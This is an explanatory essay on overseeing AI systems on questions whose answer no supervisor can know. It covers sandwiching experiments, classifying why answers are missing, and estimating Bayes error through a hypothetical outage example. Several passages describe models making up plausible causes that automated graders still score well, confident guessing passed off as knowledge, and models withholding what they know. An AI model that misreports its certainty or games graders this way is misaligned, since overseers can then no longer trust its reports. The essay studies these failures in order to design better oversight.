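# Overseeing AI on questions whose answer no supervisor can know

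## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot check unaided. These systems are mostly language models. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further with a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question, a grader scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are often based on which outputs people or other models prefer, as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains.

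Grading can be simpler when someone already has the correct answer, or ground truth. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes instructions for a grader that receives the ground truth and the model's answer and replies yes or no, depending on whether the two mean the same thing. The paper also instructs the answering model to give its best guess "without indicating uncertainty", then uses a separate prompt to get an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong.

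The overseer is the person, model, or combination of the two that does the grading. The training works only as well as the grades do. If the overseer gives high marks to answers that merely look right, the model learns to produce such answers.

Definitions of scalable oversight differ on what the overseer lacks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares two of them. In the 2016 definition, human attention is scarce and the problem is to use it efficiently. In the 2022 definition, the AI system may outperform its supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses how to give accurate training supervision when a task is too complex for people to verify directly. An overseer who lacks time, skill or computing power can get it from outside, and the proposed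 methods are ways to do that. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. In iterated amplification, an overseer builds the answer to a hard question from answers to easier ones. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, so most of what is known about them comes from theory and experiments.

### The standard test and its answer key

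The usual experiment is "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. It places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The weaker group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who take part only at the end, when they judge whether the weaker group succeeded.

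*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that carried out a simplified version of this. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, some from specialised exams in the MMLU collection and others about a story of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit for the story. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. On the exam questions, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model, which reached 66% at its best. On the story questions, participants averaged 49% alone and 77% with the model, which reached 67%. The researchers scored everything against the answers that came with the questions instead of calling in experts at the end.

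The result is meaningful only because of that answer key, which supervisors would not have in the problem the experiment stands for. After each question, the researchers showed participants the correct answer so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this "has no analog" where supervisors are genuinely uncertain, and they list the restriction to unambiguous questions among the limits of their results. They showed that a conversation with an unreliable assistant can make up for knowledge or reading time that a person lacks. Even this finding rests on a small sample of four people per task and 100 questions in each condition.

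Models have improved greatly since 2022, but the design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the expert as someone with "all the capabilities to reliably evaluate the output". Bowman's slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, give the aim as answering factual questions "no human could otherwise answer", but the harder test set they recommend includes only questions that a second specialist in the same subfield has shown to be answerable. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with research judgements on which experts disagree or make the same mistakes. Most of the experiments it recommends also need a stand-in task "where the ground truth is known".

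Nobody can score a sandwiching experiment without an answer key. Cotra anticipated this difficulty and asked how anyone would verify success once a model is better than every human at a task. Her tentative answer was that a technique that had let weaker people match stronger ones, in several fields and at several levels of ability, would probably keep working at slightly higher levels. That seems a reasonable bet about skill, but it doesn't help with a question that nobody at any level of skill can settle, because the experts who would supply the answer key are guessing too.

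The mathematical work on oversight has a similar gap. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the theory that grew out of debate has largely studied what a weak verifier can check when the other side has far more computing power. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the formal analyses treat the human judgements a protocol calls for as correct by definition. Under that convention, a human cannot be wrong about a matter the evidence leaves open, so the analyses do not cover that case.

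### Hard questions and unresolvable ones

Let E stand for the evidence available and Y for the correct answer. Now imagine an ideal reasoner, one that has all the relevant background knowledge, makes no mistakes and never runs out of computing time. P(Y given E) is the probability that this reasoner would attach to each possible answer after taking in all of E. A question is unresolvable when the largest of these probabilities,

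max over y of P(Y = y given E),

stays well short of 1.

Hardly anyone could tell by looking whether a particular 300-digit number is prime, but the digits determine the answer, so the ideal reasoner's probability is exactly 0 or 1. Scalable oversight was invented for questions of this kind. By contrast, if a coin was tossed last Tuesday and nobody looked at it, the ideal reasoner and any sensible person would both give a 50% probability that it landed heads. Extra skill or computation brings an actual predictor closer to P(Y given E) but doesn't change P(Y given E) itself. Only new evidence, which changes E, can do that.

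Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a version of this for language models. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct answer Y before anyone has seen the model's input X, and I(X;Y) is the amount of that uncertainty that seeing X removes. The ratio I(X;Y)/H(Y) is the task's reliability ceiling. A model computes an internal representation from its input, then an answer from that representation. Each step can lose information about Y but cannot add any, so the model's answer never carries more information about Y than the input did. The ceiling therefore holds for a model of any size, trained on any amount of data. However, it is an average over the whole task and does not identify which individual questions cannot be answered reliably from the input.

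Majumdar also sorts tasks into classes. One class, "ideally verifiable" tasks, includes medical diagnosis and other tasks where the input lacks some context that would determine the answer if someone supplied it. Taken literally, this definition also covers questions whose decisive records no longer exist. Classifying those questions as ideally verifiable doesn't help an overseer, because oversight depends on the evidence someone can still obtain.

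The definition needs three qualifications. First, "well short of 1" marks no sharp boundary, since 97% may be enough for deciding which piece of software to remove but far too little for convicting someone. Second, the probability depends on background assumptions, so two careful reasoners who start from different assumptions can reach different probabilities. Third, E has to include whatever the AI system has seen. If the AI has the missing fact and the human does not, the question is resolvable, and the difficulty is getting the AI to reveal that fact.

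### A thousand outages

In a hypothetical example, a company's online service has gone down 1,000 times. Shortly before each outage, engineers made two changes to the software, exactly one of which caused the failure. An AI system has to identify which change caused each outage.

Engineers call this job root cause analysis. *LLM4Log* (2026) explains that logs are especially useful for it because they preserve the order in which symptoms appeared and the error messages that link those symptoms to possible causes. In 600 of the outages, the logs survive and show which change was the cause. In the other 400, the system has overwritten them, and the remaining evidence, such as the time of the failure and a list of the files each change touched, makes one of the two changes 70% likely to be the cause.

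So the favoured change caused about 280 of the 400 outages, and the other change caused about 120. Each outage has a definite cause, but no engineer or AI can now determine it, because no surviving evidence shows which outages belong to which group. Even the ideal reasoner, which always names the favoured change, would be wrong about those 120. Its error rate is the irreducible error.

Real investigations can also end with a probable answer that no one can confirm, though without an exact figure such as 70%. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes how hackers probably obtained a cryptographic key that they used to get into customers' email. The company thought the key had leaked in a snapshot of a crashed program, which staff had moved to a less protected network where the hackers had taken over an engineer's account. Because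 of its retention policies, it no longer had logs with specific evidence of the theft, so it called this "the most probable mechanism". Even with access to its own systems, Microsoft could not confirm the explanation. Six months later, its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had exposed the key and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account, but it said it had not found a snapshot containing the key.

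An AI system in the same position may simply name a cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on reports of real cloud incidents, found that they often make up plausible-sounding causes when given little context. In one case, a model's answer was a generic "backend service, API, or database" when the actual cause was a configuration change to a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across servers. The automatic scoring still rated the answer highly because its wording overlapped with that of the true explanation. The researchers could tell the answer was wrong because they had the true explanation. Nobody has it for the 400 outages, so a confident guess (an answer stated with more certainty than the evidence, or the model's own belief, supports) can be mistaken for knowledge.

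### Noise, ignorance and honest confidence

The 70% in the outage example reflects noise, which is uncertainty that comes from variation in the outcome itself, given the evidence. Outages that look alike on the surviving evidence had different causes. Ignorance is uncertainty that comes from what a particular predictor has not learned or worked out, as when an AI gives 50% because it has not learned that the list of files is informative. The technical literature calls noise aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether the word means head or tail as about how the coin will land, but a dictionary removes only the uncertainty about the word. They also warn that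 the distinction depends on the setting. In the outage example, the uncertainty counts as noise only relative to the surviving evidence, because every outage had a definite cause and the restored logs would reveal it.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. When it is good, about 70% of the claims made with 70% confidence are true. Calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. In Bowman and colleagues' study, the average gap between participants' stated confidence and their accuracy doubled from 6 to 12 percentage points when the assistant helped them with the exam questions. Even perfect calibration may not show which answers are wrong. An AI that got 880 of its 1,000 outage answers right would be perfectly calibrated if it gave each answer 88% confidence, but an engineer still wouldn't know which ones to doubt.

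A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading stated probabilities under which reporting the probability one actually believes gives the best expected score. The common rules would give a better score to an AI that says 100% for the 600 outages and 70% for the 400 than to one that says 88% throughout.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Current models rarely abstain unprompted. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), two models that were not warned that some questions had no answer chose "I don't know" for only about a tenth of the medical questions where it was the correct choice. An AI should abstain only when the evidence is not enough to settle the answer. If it declined to answer for all 1,000 outages, it would miss the 600 that can be settled from the logs. *SILICA* (2026) tested whether models abstain at the right times, using small invented languages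 in which the researchers could prove whether the examples determined an answer. In all eight test conditions, models answered at nearly the same rate whether or not the examples determined one.

An overseer who has to grade an AI on the 1,000 outages first sorts them, because an overwritten log calls for different treatment from a log that nobody has read yet. The overseer then estimates how often the best possible answerer would be right. Without that estimate, a score of 70% on the 400 looks like poor work. If the AI scores below the estimate, the overseer has to find out how much of its uncertainty is ignorance, which training might reduce, and how much is noise. The next step is to choose a reward that doesn't teach confident guessing and that covers both answers someone can check later and answers no one ever will. Along the way, the overseer may have two AI systems debate the cause,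 or try to find out what the AI itself believes. Finally, the overseer has to audit the answers for guesses and decide what to do about an outage whose cause will never be known while two suspect changes are still running.

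## Sorting questions by why the answer is missing

A question about what caused an outage can lack an answer for different reasons. The log may exist, but nobody has read it yet. The log may be lost, but the AI read it first. Engineers may be planning to rerun one of the changes next week, which would show whether it brings the service down. The log may be lost with nothing to replace it. Or the engineers may agree about everything that happened but disagree about what counts as "the cause". A grading rule that works in one of these cases can do harm in another, so the overseer has to find out why the answer is missing before grading anything.

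| Why the answer is missing | Test | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to check | The existing evidence would settle the question if someone worked through all of it | Spend more on checking, or make checking cheaper |
| Known to the model but not to people | The AI has had access to something the overseer has not | Get the AI to disclose it |
| Settled by a later event | Someone can name a date and a source that will give the answer | Record a probability now and score it then |
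| Lost from the evidence for good | Someone has confirmed that the deciding records no longer exist and that no new evidence is coming | Ask for a probability, and don't penalise the AI for failing to be certain |
| No single right answer | Two people who agree on all the facts could still answer differently | Reword the question, or ask for the case for each position |

### Applying the tests

Sorting starts with the wording, because nobody can look for evidence on a question with no definite meaning. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. It suggests asking instead what score the country will get in a named report for a named year. Rewording also helps with some questions about outages. If one change contained a bug and another sent enough traffic to trigger it, "which change caused the outage?"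 has two defensible answers, and asking "which change contained the bug?" narrows them to one.

Rewording a question does not help when the dispute is about values. Whether a company should release software more slowly to have fewer outages depends on how much it cares about speed. An AI can estimate the delays and outages each policy would cause, but there is no correct choice for it to report. Disagreement among graders may be a sign of such a question, though people also disagree about questions that have a right answer.

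Next, the overseer compares what the AI has seen with what people have seen. An AI agent with access to the servers might have read a log an hour before the system overwrote it. The overseer couldn't tell this from the surviving files, so they also need a record of what the AI opened. An AI that read the log should get no credit for answering "I don't know". Getting the information out of it may be difficult. Alignment researchers use the term "inaccessible information" for what a model knows but no available training method reliably gets it to report.

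If the AI does not have the answer either, enough work might still extract it from existing evidence, such as a log in an obscure format. Answers to questions like this take a lot of work to check, and methods such as debate can help.

Other questions can't be answered from today's evidence but will be answerable later. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes instructions for language models that write forecasting questions from news articles. Each question needs a month and year for its resolution and an outcome that the article alone can verify. Sometimes the overseer can arrange the deciding event. For example, engineers investigating an outage can rerun a suspect change on a copy of the system, and if the copy crashes, they have new evidence about the cause. The AI should state its probability beforehand, so that it can't fit its answer to the result.

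An overseer shouldn't conclude by elimination alone that the remaining questions are permanently unanswerable, because failing to find a log is weak evidence that no copy exists. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, considers automated decisions whose correct outcome becomes known late or never. He separates whether a decision was right from whether the records are complete enough to reconstruct it, because an auditor can examine the records without ever learning the outcome. For the outages, an overseer would list the records that would identify the cause and confirm that each one is gone, including backups and copies other companies hold. Solozobov supports his framework by analysis rather than a trial on working systems, but this part requires little more than careful record-keeping.

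### Two sorting errors

Suppose 100 of the 600 surviving logs are in a format that nobody on the team can read, and the overseer classifies those outages as lost. The AI then gets full credit for answering "I don't know" about them. Decoding the format would take effort without increasing that credit, so training teaches the AI to give up on questions it could have answered. The mistake also tends to last, because people stop trying to read the logs and so don't discover that they could be decoded.

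The opposite mistake is to treat the 400 outages with overwritten logs as merely difficult. The overseer then mistakes "I don't know" for a lack of effort and a detailed story about one of the changes for good work, so the AI learns to supply a story every time. Without the logs, the overseer can never find out which stories are wrong, and may keep paying for longer investigations that cannot raise the AI's accuracy above 70%.

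An overseer who can't tell whether a question is hard or unresolvable can ask for a probability and set a date to revisit it. If the log really is gone, 70% is a fair answer. If somebody later decodes the log, the overseer can score the 70% against the actual cause.

### Mathematical problems that looked out of reach

In 2026, AI solved several problems that experts had expected to stay open for years, and in one case most of them had also expected the wrong answer. That problem concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The obvious way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had brought the power down to about 2.371. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the product has n² entries. Many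 researchers expected it to be exactly 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in that value. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he recalls being sceptical only because he had seen no strong argument for it.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is 9/4. In October it had published a method that reaches 9/4, and outside researchers soon found their own proofs that 9/4 can be reached. The November proof shows that no method can do better. Aaronson had never expected a result of that type to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. A computer has checked the exponent in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify line by line.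 *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild of the formal proof, which passed two separate checking programs.

An overseer who had used expert opinion as the answer key in 2025 would have marked 9/4 wrong and trained the AI to answer 2. Expert consensus is often the best available evidence about the ground truth, but it can be wrong. An overseer who had instead classified the question as unanswerable would have mistakenly rewarded the AI for not trying.

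Predictions about timing also did badly. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that a dinner companion asked him on 19 November whether AI was still several years from proving the hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He woke the next morning to news of a proof, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced with Anthropic's models in 17.4 million lines of Lean. No person could read a proof that long in reasonable time, which makes this a clear example of a question whose answer takes a lot of work to check. A day later, independent mathematicians had verified the proof with several proof-checkers, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP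 ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

So an unsolved question may well be knowable. These cases don't show that every question is, because mathematics is unusual in that nearly all its evidence is available from the start. Mathematicians also set a high standard for calling a question unresolvable. They have proved that the standard axioms cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

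### Sorting and grading without an answer key

Outside mathematics there is rarely a proof to check. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) filtered about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites, where people post questions for others to answer. It kept questions that were at least two years old, had enough views and votes, and had no answers at all, which left 33,916. One language model then attempted each question, and another judged whether the question was well defined, solvable in principle and objective. A question had to meet all three criteria in each of three separate runs. The second model also had to rate the attempted answer as no more than 40% likely to be right, and experts as no more than 70% likely to solve the question. That left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose 500.

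The yes-or-no filters do much of the sorting an overseer needs. Well-defined, objective questions should have a single right answer, and a question solvable in principle shouldn't depend on lost evidence. But a language model made these judgements, and nobody had the answers to check them against. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may be unsolved only because few people have tried. Others could be impossible to answer. For example, the collection includes requests to name a book from part of its plot, and no book will fit if the person asking has misremembered the plot.

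To grade answers, the researchers built "validators", language-model judges designed mainly to rule out wrong answers. The more elaborate ones check for factual and logical errors, judge whether the answer is correct and complete, and guess the question from the answer to compare it with the real question. Testing the validators still required an answer key, so the researchers used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with known answers. Of the answers the best validator passed, 40% were right (its precision). The reported percentages imply that it passed 40 answers, 16 of them right, and rejected another 49 right ones. Its overall accuracy was 85%, lower than the 87% a validator would have scored by rejecting everything, because only 65 of the 500 answers were right.

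On the unsolved questions, the top model, OpenAI's o3-pro, got 75 of its 500 answers (15%) past the validator. Across all the models tested, 144 questions had an answer that passed. Human reviewers could check 91 of these and accepted 10. Many of the rejected answers cited nonexistent references, which the validator did not detect. The proportion accepted is probably too low, because it is easier to confirm that an answer is wrong than that it is right. It also comes from 2025 models, which are far behind current ones.

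The ten accepted answers show that some questions left unanswered for years were only hard or neglected. Failures are much less informative, because a question that every model fails to answer may be very difficult or may have no recoverable answer, and the validators cannot tell which. Nie and colleagues keep the questions open on a public website where experts can review new attempts, which seems right for questions that nobody can yet sort.

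### Outcomes that a decision hides

Sometimes the answer is missing because someone's decision prevented anyone from observing it. A company that rejects an applicant never finds out how well that person would have done the job. This is called the selective labels problem, and *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives lending and bail as further examples. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant will return without committing another offence only if it grants bail. Similarly, if an AI blocks a software change, nobody sees whether the change would have caused an outage.

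No one can ever observe how the rejected applicant would have performed. The outcomes that are recorded can also mislead, because they come only from people who were selected. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a hiring manager who demands higher predicted productivity from African American applicants than from white ones. The manager hires few African Americans, and those hired have met a higher standard. The more biased the manager was, therefore, the more productive an algorithm trained on the firm's records will predict African American applicants to be. An overseer who knew only that the manager was biased might well expect the opposite.

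Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, faced this problem at a Fortune 500 company, where they could see hiring outcomes only for applicants who were interviewed. One remedy was to infer the missing outcomes from similar applicants who were interviewed. That works only if recruiters weren't acting on information absent from the data, which is plausible here because the data contained largely the same résumé information that recruiters saw, and recruiters had not met the applicants. The company also assigned applicants at random to screeners, some of whom were more lenient than others. Lenient screeners interview people whom strict ones would reject, which reveals outcomes that would otherwise be missing. Applicants who got past strict screeners did no better than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests the strict screeners had no useful private information.

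In other settings, the missing answers are harder to correct for. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. When the decision-maker knew more than the data contain, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range for how well an algorithm would perform, unless the analyst makes stronger assumptions.

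It may be better to collect some of the outcomes that would otherwise go unobserved. Li and colleagues tested an algorithm that gives extra weight to applicants it is uncertain about, so that interviews produce outcomes for kinds of people the company had rarely considered. They estimated that the company would hire 27% of the applicants this algorithm picked for interview. That is lower than the 32% for an algorithm that simply picked the likeliest hires, but well above the 10% for human recruiters. An overseer could do something similar with blocked software changes by running a random sample of them on a test system.

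Selection could also affect which outages have known causes. If engineers save logs only when an outage looks serious, the 600 known causes come from outages that looked serious, and the overseer can't assume that the other 400 follow the same pattern.

### Questions that forecasting platforms annul

A carefully worded forecasting question may still never get an answer. Metaculus' *What will be the total aggregate score given to Russia* (2022) asked what score Freedom House, an organisation that rates political freedom, would give Russia in 2023. It named a source and a year, much like the question Metaculus recommends in place of the one about American collapse. Metaculus annulled the Russia question after 36 people had made forecasts, so no forecast counted as right or wrong.

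Annulment is fair to the forecasters, but it biases the overall record if the annulled questions differ from the rest. With the outages, the bias would be severe. Two AIs might both identify the cause of all 600 outages with surviving logs, but differ on the other 400, where one gives the favoured change a 70% probability and the other claims to be certain. An overseer who drops the 400 removes the only outages on which the AIs behave differently, and so gives both a perfect score.

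The overseer can at least work out how much the dropped questions matter. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI forecasting system on questions, some of whose answers may have leaked through web searches. It scored the system once without the suspect questions and once with the forecast on each suspect question replaced by 50%, and concluded that leaks had not materially affected performance. It used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so an overseer can make the same substitution when nobody knows the outcome. This doesn't give the worst case, because a forecast of 99% scores 0.98 if the event doesn't happen. To find the full range, the overseer has to score each dropped forecast as if the event had happened and again as if it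 hadn't.

Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, can also pay out at a probability instead of cancelling the bets. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* discusses a market on whether someone will be happy with a headset they are thinking of buying. If the price falls low enough, they won't buy it, and nobody will find out whether they would have been happy with it. Paying out at the market price would then let a rich trader profit by pushing the price down to 1%. The author thinks few traders would risk this, since the buyer might buy the headset anyway and like it, leaving them with heavy losses. An overseer who graded answers about the 400 outages by how well they matched the prevailing opinion would have no such protection, because the true cause will never be known.

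## Estimating the best accuracy the evidence allows

An overseer who knew the true probabilities could calculate the ideal reasoner's error rate exactly. For a question with two possible answers, let p be the true probability of one of them given the evidence. The ideal reasoner names the likelier answer, so it is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two probabilities. The irreducible error for a whole set of questions is the average of these, and statisticians call it the Bayes error:

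Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p).

In the 600 outages with surviving logs, p is 0 or 1, so they add nothing to the expected number of errors. Each of the other 400 adds 0.3. The Bayes error is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, and the best accuracy anyone can expect is 88%. With more than two possible answers, the Bayes error is the average of one minus the probability of the most likely answer.

Nobody can mark the answers to the 400, so comparing an AI with this ceiling requires a test set with known answers. Engineers could make one from 1,000 outages whose logs all survive by hiding 400 of the logs from the AI. If the hidden cases resemble the lost ones, the ceiling is again 88%, and a reported accuracy of 95% would suggest a problem with the test. The AI might have found the causes in another file, such as a report written after the investigation. Or the developers might have tuned the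 AI on these same outages, so that it fits them better than it would fit new ones (overfitting). Luck can explain only a small excess. The ideal reasoner's number of errors would vary between such test sets with a standard deviation of about 9, so a score of 89% is unremarkable. A score of 92% would require 40 fewer errors than expected, a difference of more than four standard deviations.

### Averaging stated probabilities

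Calculating the 12% required knowing p, which a real overseer has to estimate. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes error from soft labels, which are probabilities attached to examples in place of a single right answer. The method takes the smaller of c and 1 − c for each question, where c is the soft label, and averages the results. If every soft label equals the true probability, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples of questions equals the Bayes error. By the paper's bound, 1,000 such labels are enough to put the estimate within about 2.1 percentage points of the Bayes error at least 95% of the time. The method trains no model and uses only the soft labels, so a hospital could apply it to doctors' recorded confidence without storing any patient data.

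Real soft labels are noisy, and the smaller-of-two rule keeps the noise from averaging out. Suppose the favoured change is 70% likely to be the cause, but one engineer puts it at 40% and another at 100%. Their average is right, but the rule gives 0.4 for the first engineer and 0 for the second, which averages 0.2 instead of 0.3. Ishida and colleagues give a correction that works if the overseer also knows which answer is truly likelier. The overseer averages the probabilities that the engineers gave to the other answer, here 0.6 and 0, and gets 0.3. The correction doubles the margin of error. It suits cases like the outages, where everyone may know which change the file list points to but not how strongly.

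The estimate stays biased when the errors in the probabilities all lean one way. In simulations, Ishida and colleagues also trained a neural network and used its probabilities in the formula. Their estimates of the unavoidable error were mostly too low, which they attributed to the overconfidence of neural networks. An overseer who took the probabilities from the AI being graded could set the accuracy ceiling too high for the same reason, and would then blame the AI for errors that no one could avoid.

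### Counting votes

People who build datasets rarely ask for probabilities. More often they ask several people for an answer and use the share of votes as the soft label. Ishida and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and ships, for which other researchers had already gathered about 50 people's labels per test image. Ishida's team merged the ten kinds into two classes in four different ways, estimated the Bayes error for each, and compared it with the error rates of four image classifiers. The best classifier, a neural network called a Vision Transformer, had an error rate below the estimated Bayes error in all four cases, though in theory no classifier can do better than the Bayes error.

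The researchers first suspected overfitting, because some test images are near-copies of training images. Replacing the copies raised the classifier's error slightly, and using a fresh test set raised it much more, but it stayed below the estimate. They attributed this to the two sets of labels being based on different evidence. The original labels began as the search terms that had found the full-size pictures online. The 50 annotators saw only versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so their answers were less certain than the original labels. When the researchers instead scored the classifier against labels drawn from the annotators' answers, its error matched the estimate or slightly exceeded it. An error below the estimate can therefore also mean that whoever wrote the answer key saw more than the people who supplied the probabilities.

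New labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, gave a less puzzling result. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48% and an ordinary network's error was 3.85%, so a better network could gain very little.

Collecting fifty votes per question is often impractical, and with only a few votes the estimate is too low on average. Suppose the favoured change in an outage has a 70% probability, and each vote is an independent random draw with a 70% chance of being for that change. Three votes are unanimous with probability 0.343 + 0.027 = 0.37, and the estimate is then 0. Otherwise they split two to one and the estimate is 1/3. The average estimate is 0.63 × 1/3 = 0.21, below the true value of 0.30. A single vote always gives an estimate of 0, because there are no other votes to differ from it.

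| Votes per outage | Average estimate for one of the 400 | Bayes error implied for all 1,000 | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 8.4% | 91.6% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 12% | 88% |

*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this bias is never upward. For clear-cut questions the bias falls in proportion to the number of votes, but for questions near an even split it may fall only with the square root of that number. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 50 votes per image, the earlier bound on the bias was 0.557, which is useless because the Bayes error of a two-answer task cannot exceed 0.5. The new bound is 0.00276. This is probably too low, because it assumes that the Bayes error is no higher than the Vision Transformer's 0.05%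 error on the original labels. The annotators' votes imply a higher Bayes error.

A worse problem is that people name the cause they think most likely, rather than choosing between causes in proportion to their probabilities. An engineer who thinks the favoured change is 70% likely to be the cause will name it every time. If 50 engineers reason this way, the vote share is 100% and the estimated Bayes error is zero, and asking another 50 would give the same result. The overseer would conclude that the 400 outages are as easy as the 600, and would treat an AI that honestly reports 70% as underconfident.

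Disagreement can also overstate the uncertainty. If half the engineers misread a surviving log, their votes split evenly on a question that the evidence settles. Vote shares are trustworthy when the goal is to predict what a randomly chosen person would say, which is arguably the case for some judgements about language. Ushio and colleagues use one such dataset, ChaosNLI, which has 100 people's labels for each example. For a question about what caused an outage, it is better to ask each engineer separately for a probability before they discuss the case.

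### Correcting biased probabilities

Engineers may give inaccurate probabilities, and Ushio and colleagues show that calibrating these soft labels against known outcomes isn't enough to make the estimate of Bayes error accurate. If engineers made the two changes in a fixed order and the first change caused exactly half of the 1,000 outages, someone who looked at no evidence could say "50%" every time and be perfectly calibrated. The formula would then give a Bayes error of 50%, when the truth is 12%. On average, calibrated labels that ignore some of the evidence can push the estimate up but not down, whereas a small number of votes pushes it down.

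Ushio and colleagues recommend correcting the soft labels with isotonic calibration, which needs one actual outcome for each question. It sorts the questions by soft label, then finds the probabilities that best fit the outcomes in squared error without ever decreasing along the sorted list. The researchers prove that the resulting estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of questions grows, provided the original labels rank the questions correctly. An engineer who says 90% whenever the true probability is 70% can therefore still be useful, but one who says 50% about everything can't, because those answers don't rank the questions. On CIFAR-10, where the annotators had seen only the shrunken pictures, the original estimate was much too high, and the calibration methods lowered it to a far more reasonable level. The 400 outages have no recorded outcomes, so an overseer would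 have to calibrate on outcomes from the test set with hidden logs.

The meaning of the estimate also depends on what counts as the outcome. Ishida and colleagues applied their method to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, by converting reviewers' scores into probabilities of acceptance. The estimated Bayes error ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022. The recorded outcome is the committee's decision, so the estimate measures how well scores predict decisions. Ushio and colleagues, who assembled 32,829 ICLR submissions, describe the Bayes error as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one, which seems to claim too much. If a committee followed the scores mechanically, the Bayes error would be zero even if the committee rejected good papers and accepted bad ones.

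### Comparing similar cases

An overseer who has outcomes but no probabilities can estimate the Bayes error from pairs of similar cases. The nearest-neighbour rule guesses that a question has the same answer as the most similar question whose answer someone already knows. If both have the same p, the guess is wrong whenever their outcomes differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, with unlimited data, the error rate R of this rule lies between the Bayes error B and 2B(1 − B). Turned round, this gives limits on B:

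(1 − √(1 − 2R)) / 2 ≤ B ≤ R.

On the outages with hidden logs, the rule would be wrong 0.4 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 16.8% of the time, so the Bayes error must lie between 9.3% and 16.8%. That range contains the true 12% but is rather wide. On the 400 alone, the rule's error rate is 42% and the lower limit is 30%, which is exactly the true Bayes error because those outages all have the same p.

With limited data, even the nearest case may not be very similar. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) compared seven estimators on six collections of images and text. All seven estimators needed the data converted into a more suitable form first. Converting it can discard information, which raises the error the overseer is trying to measure.

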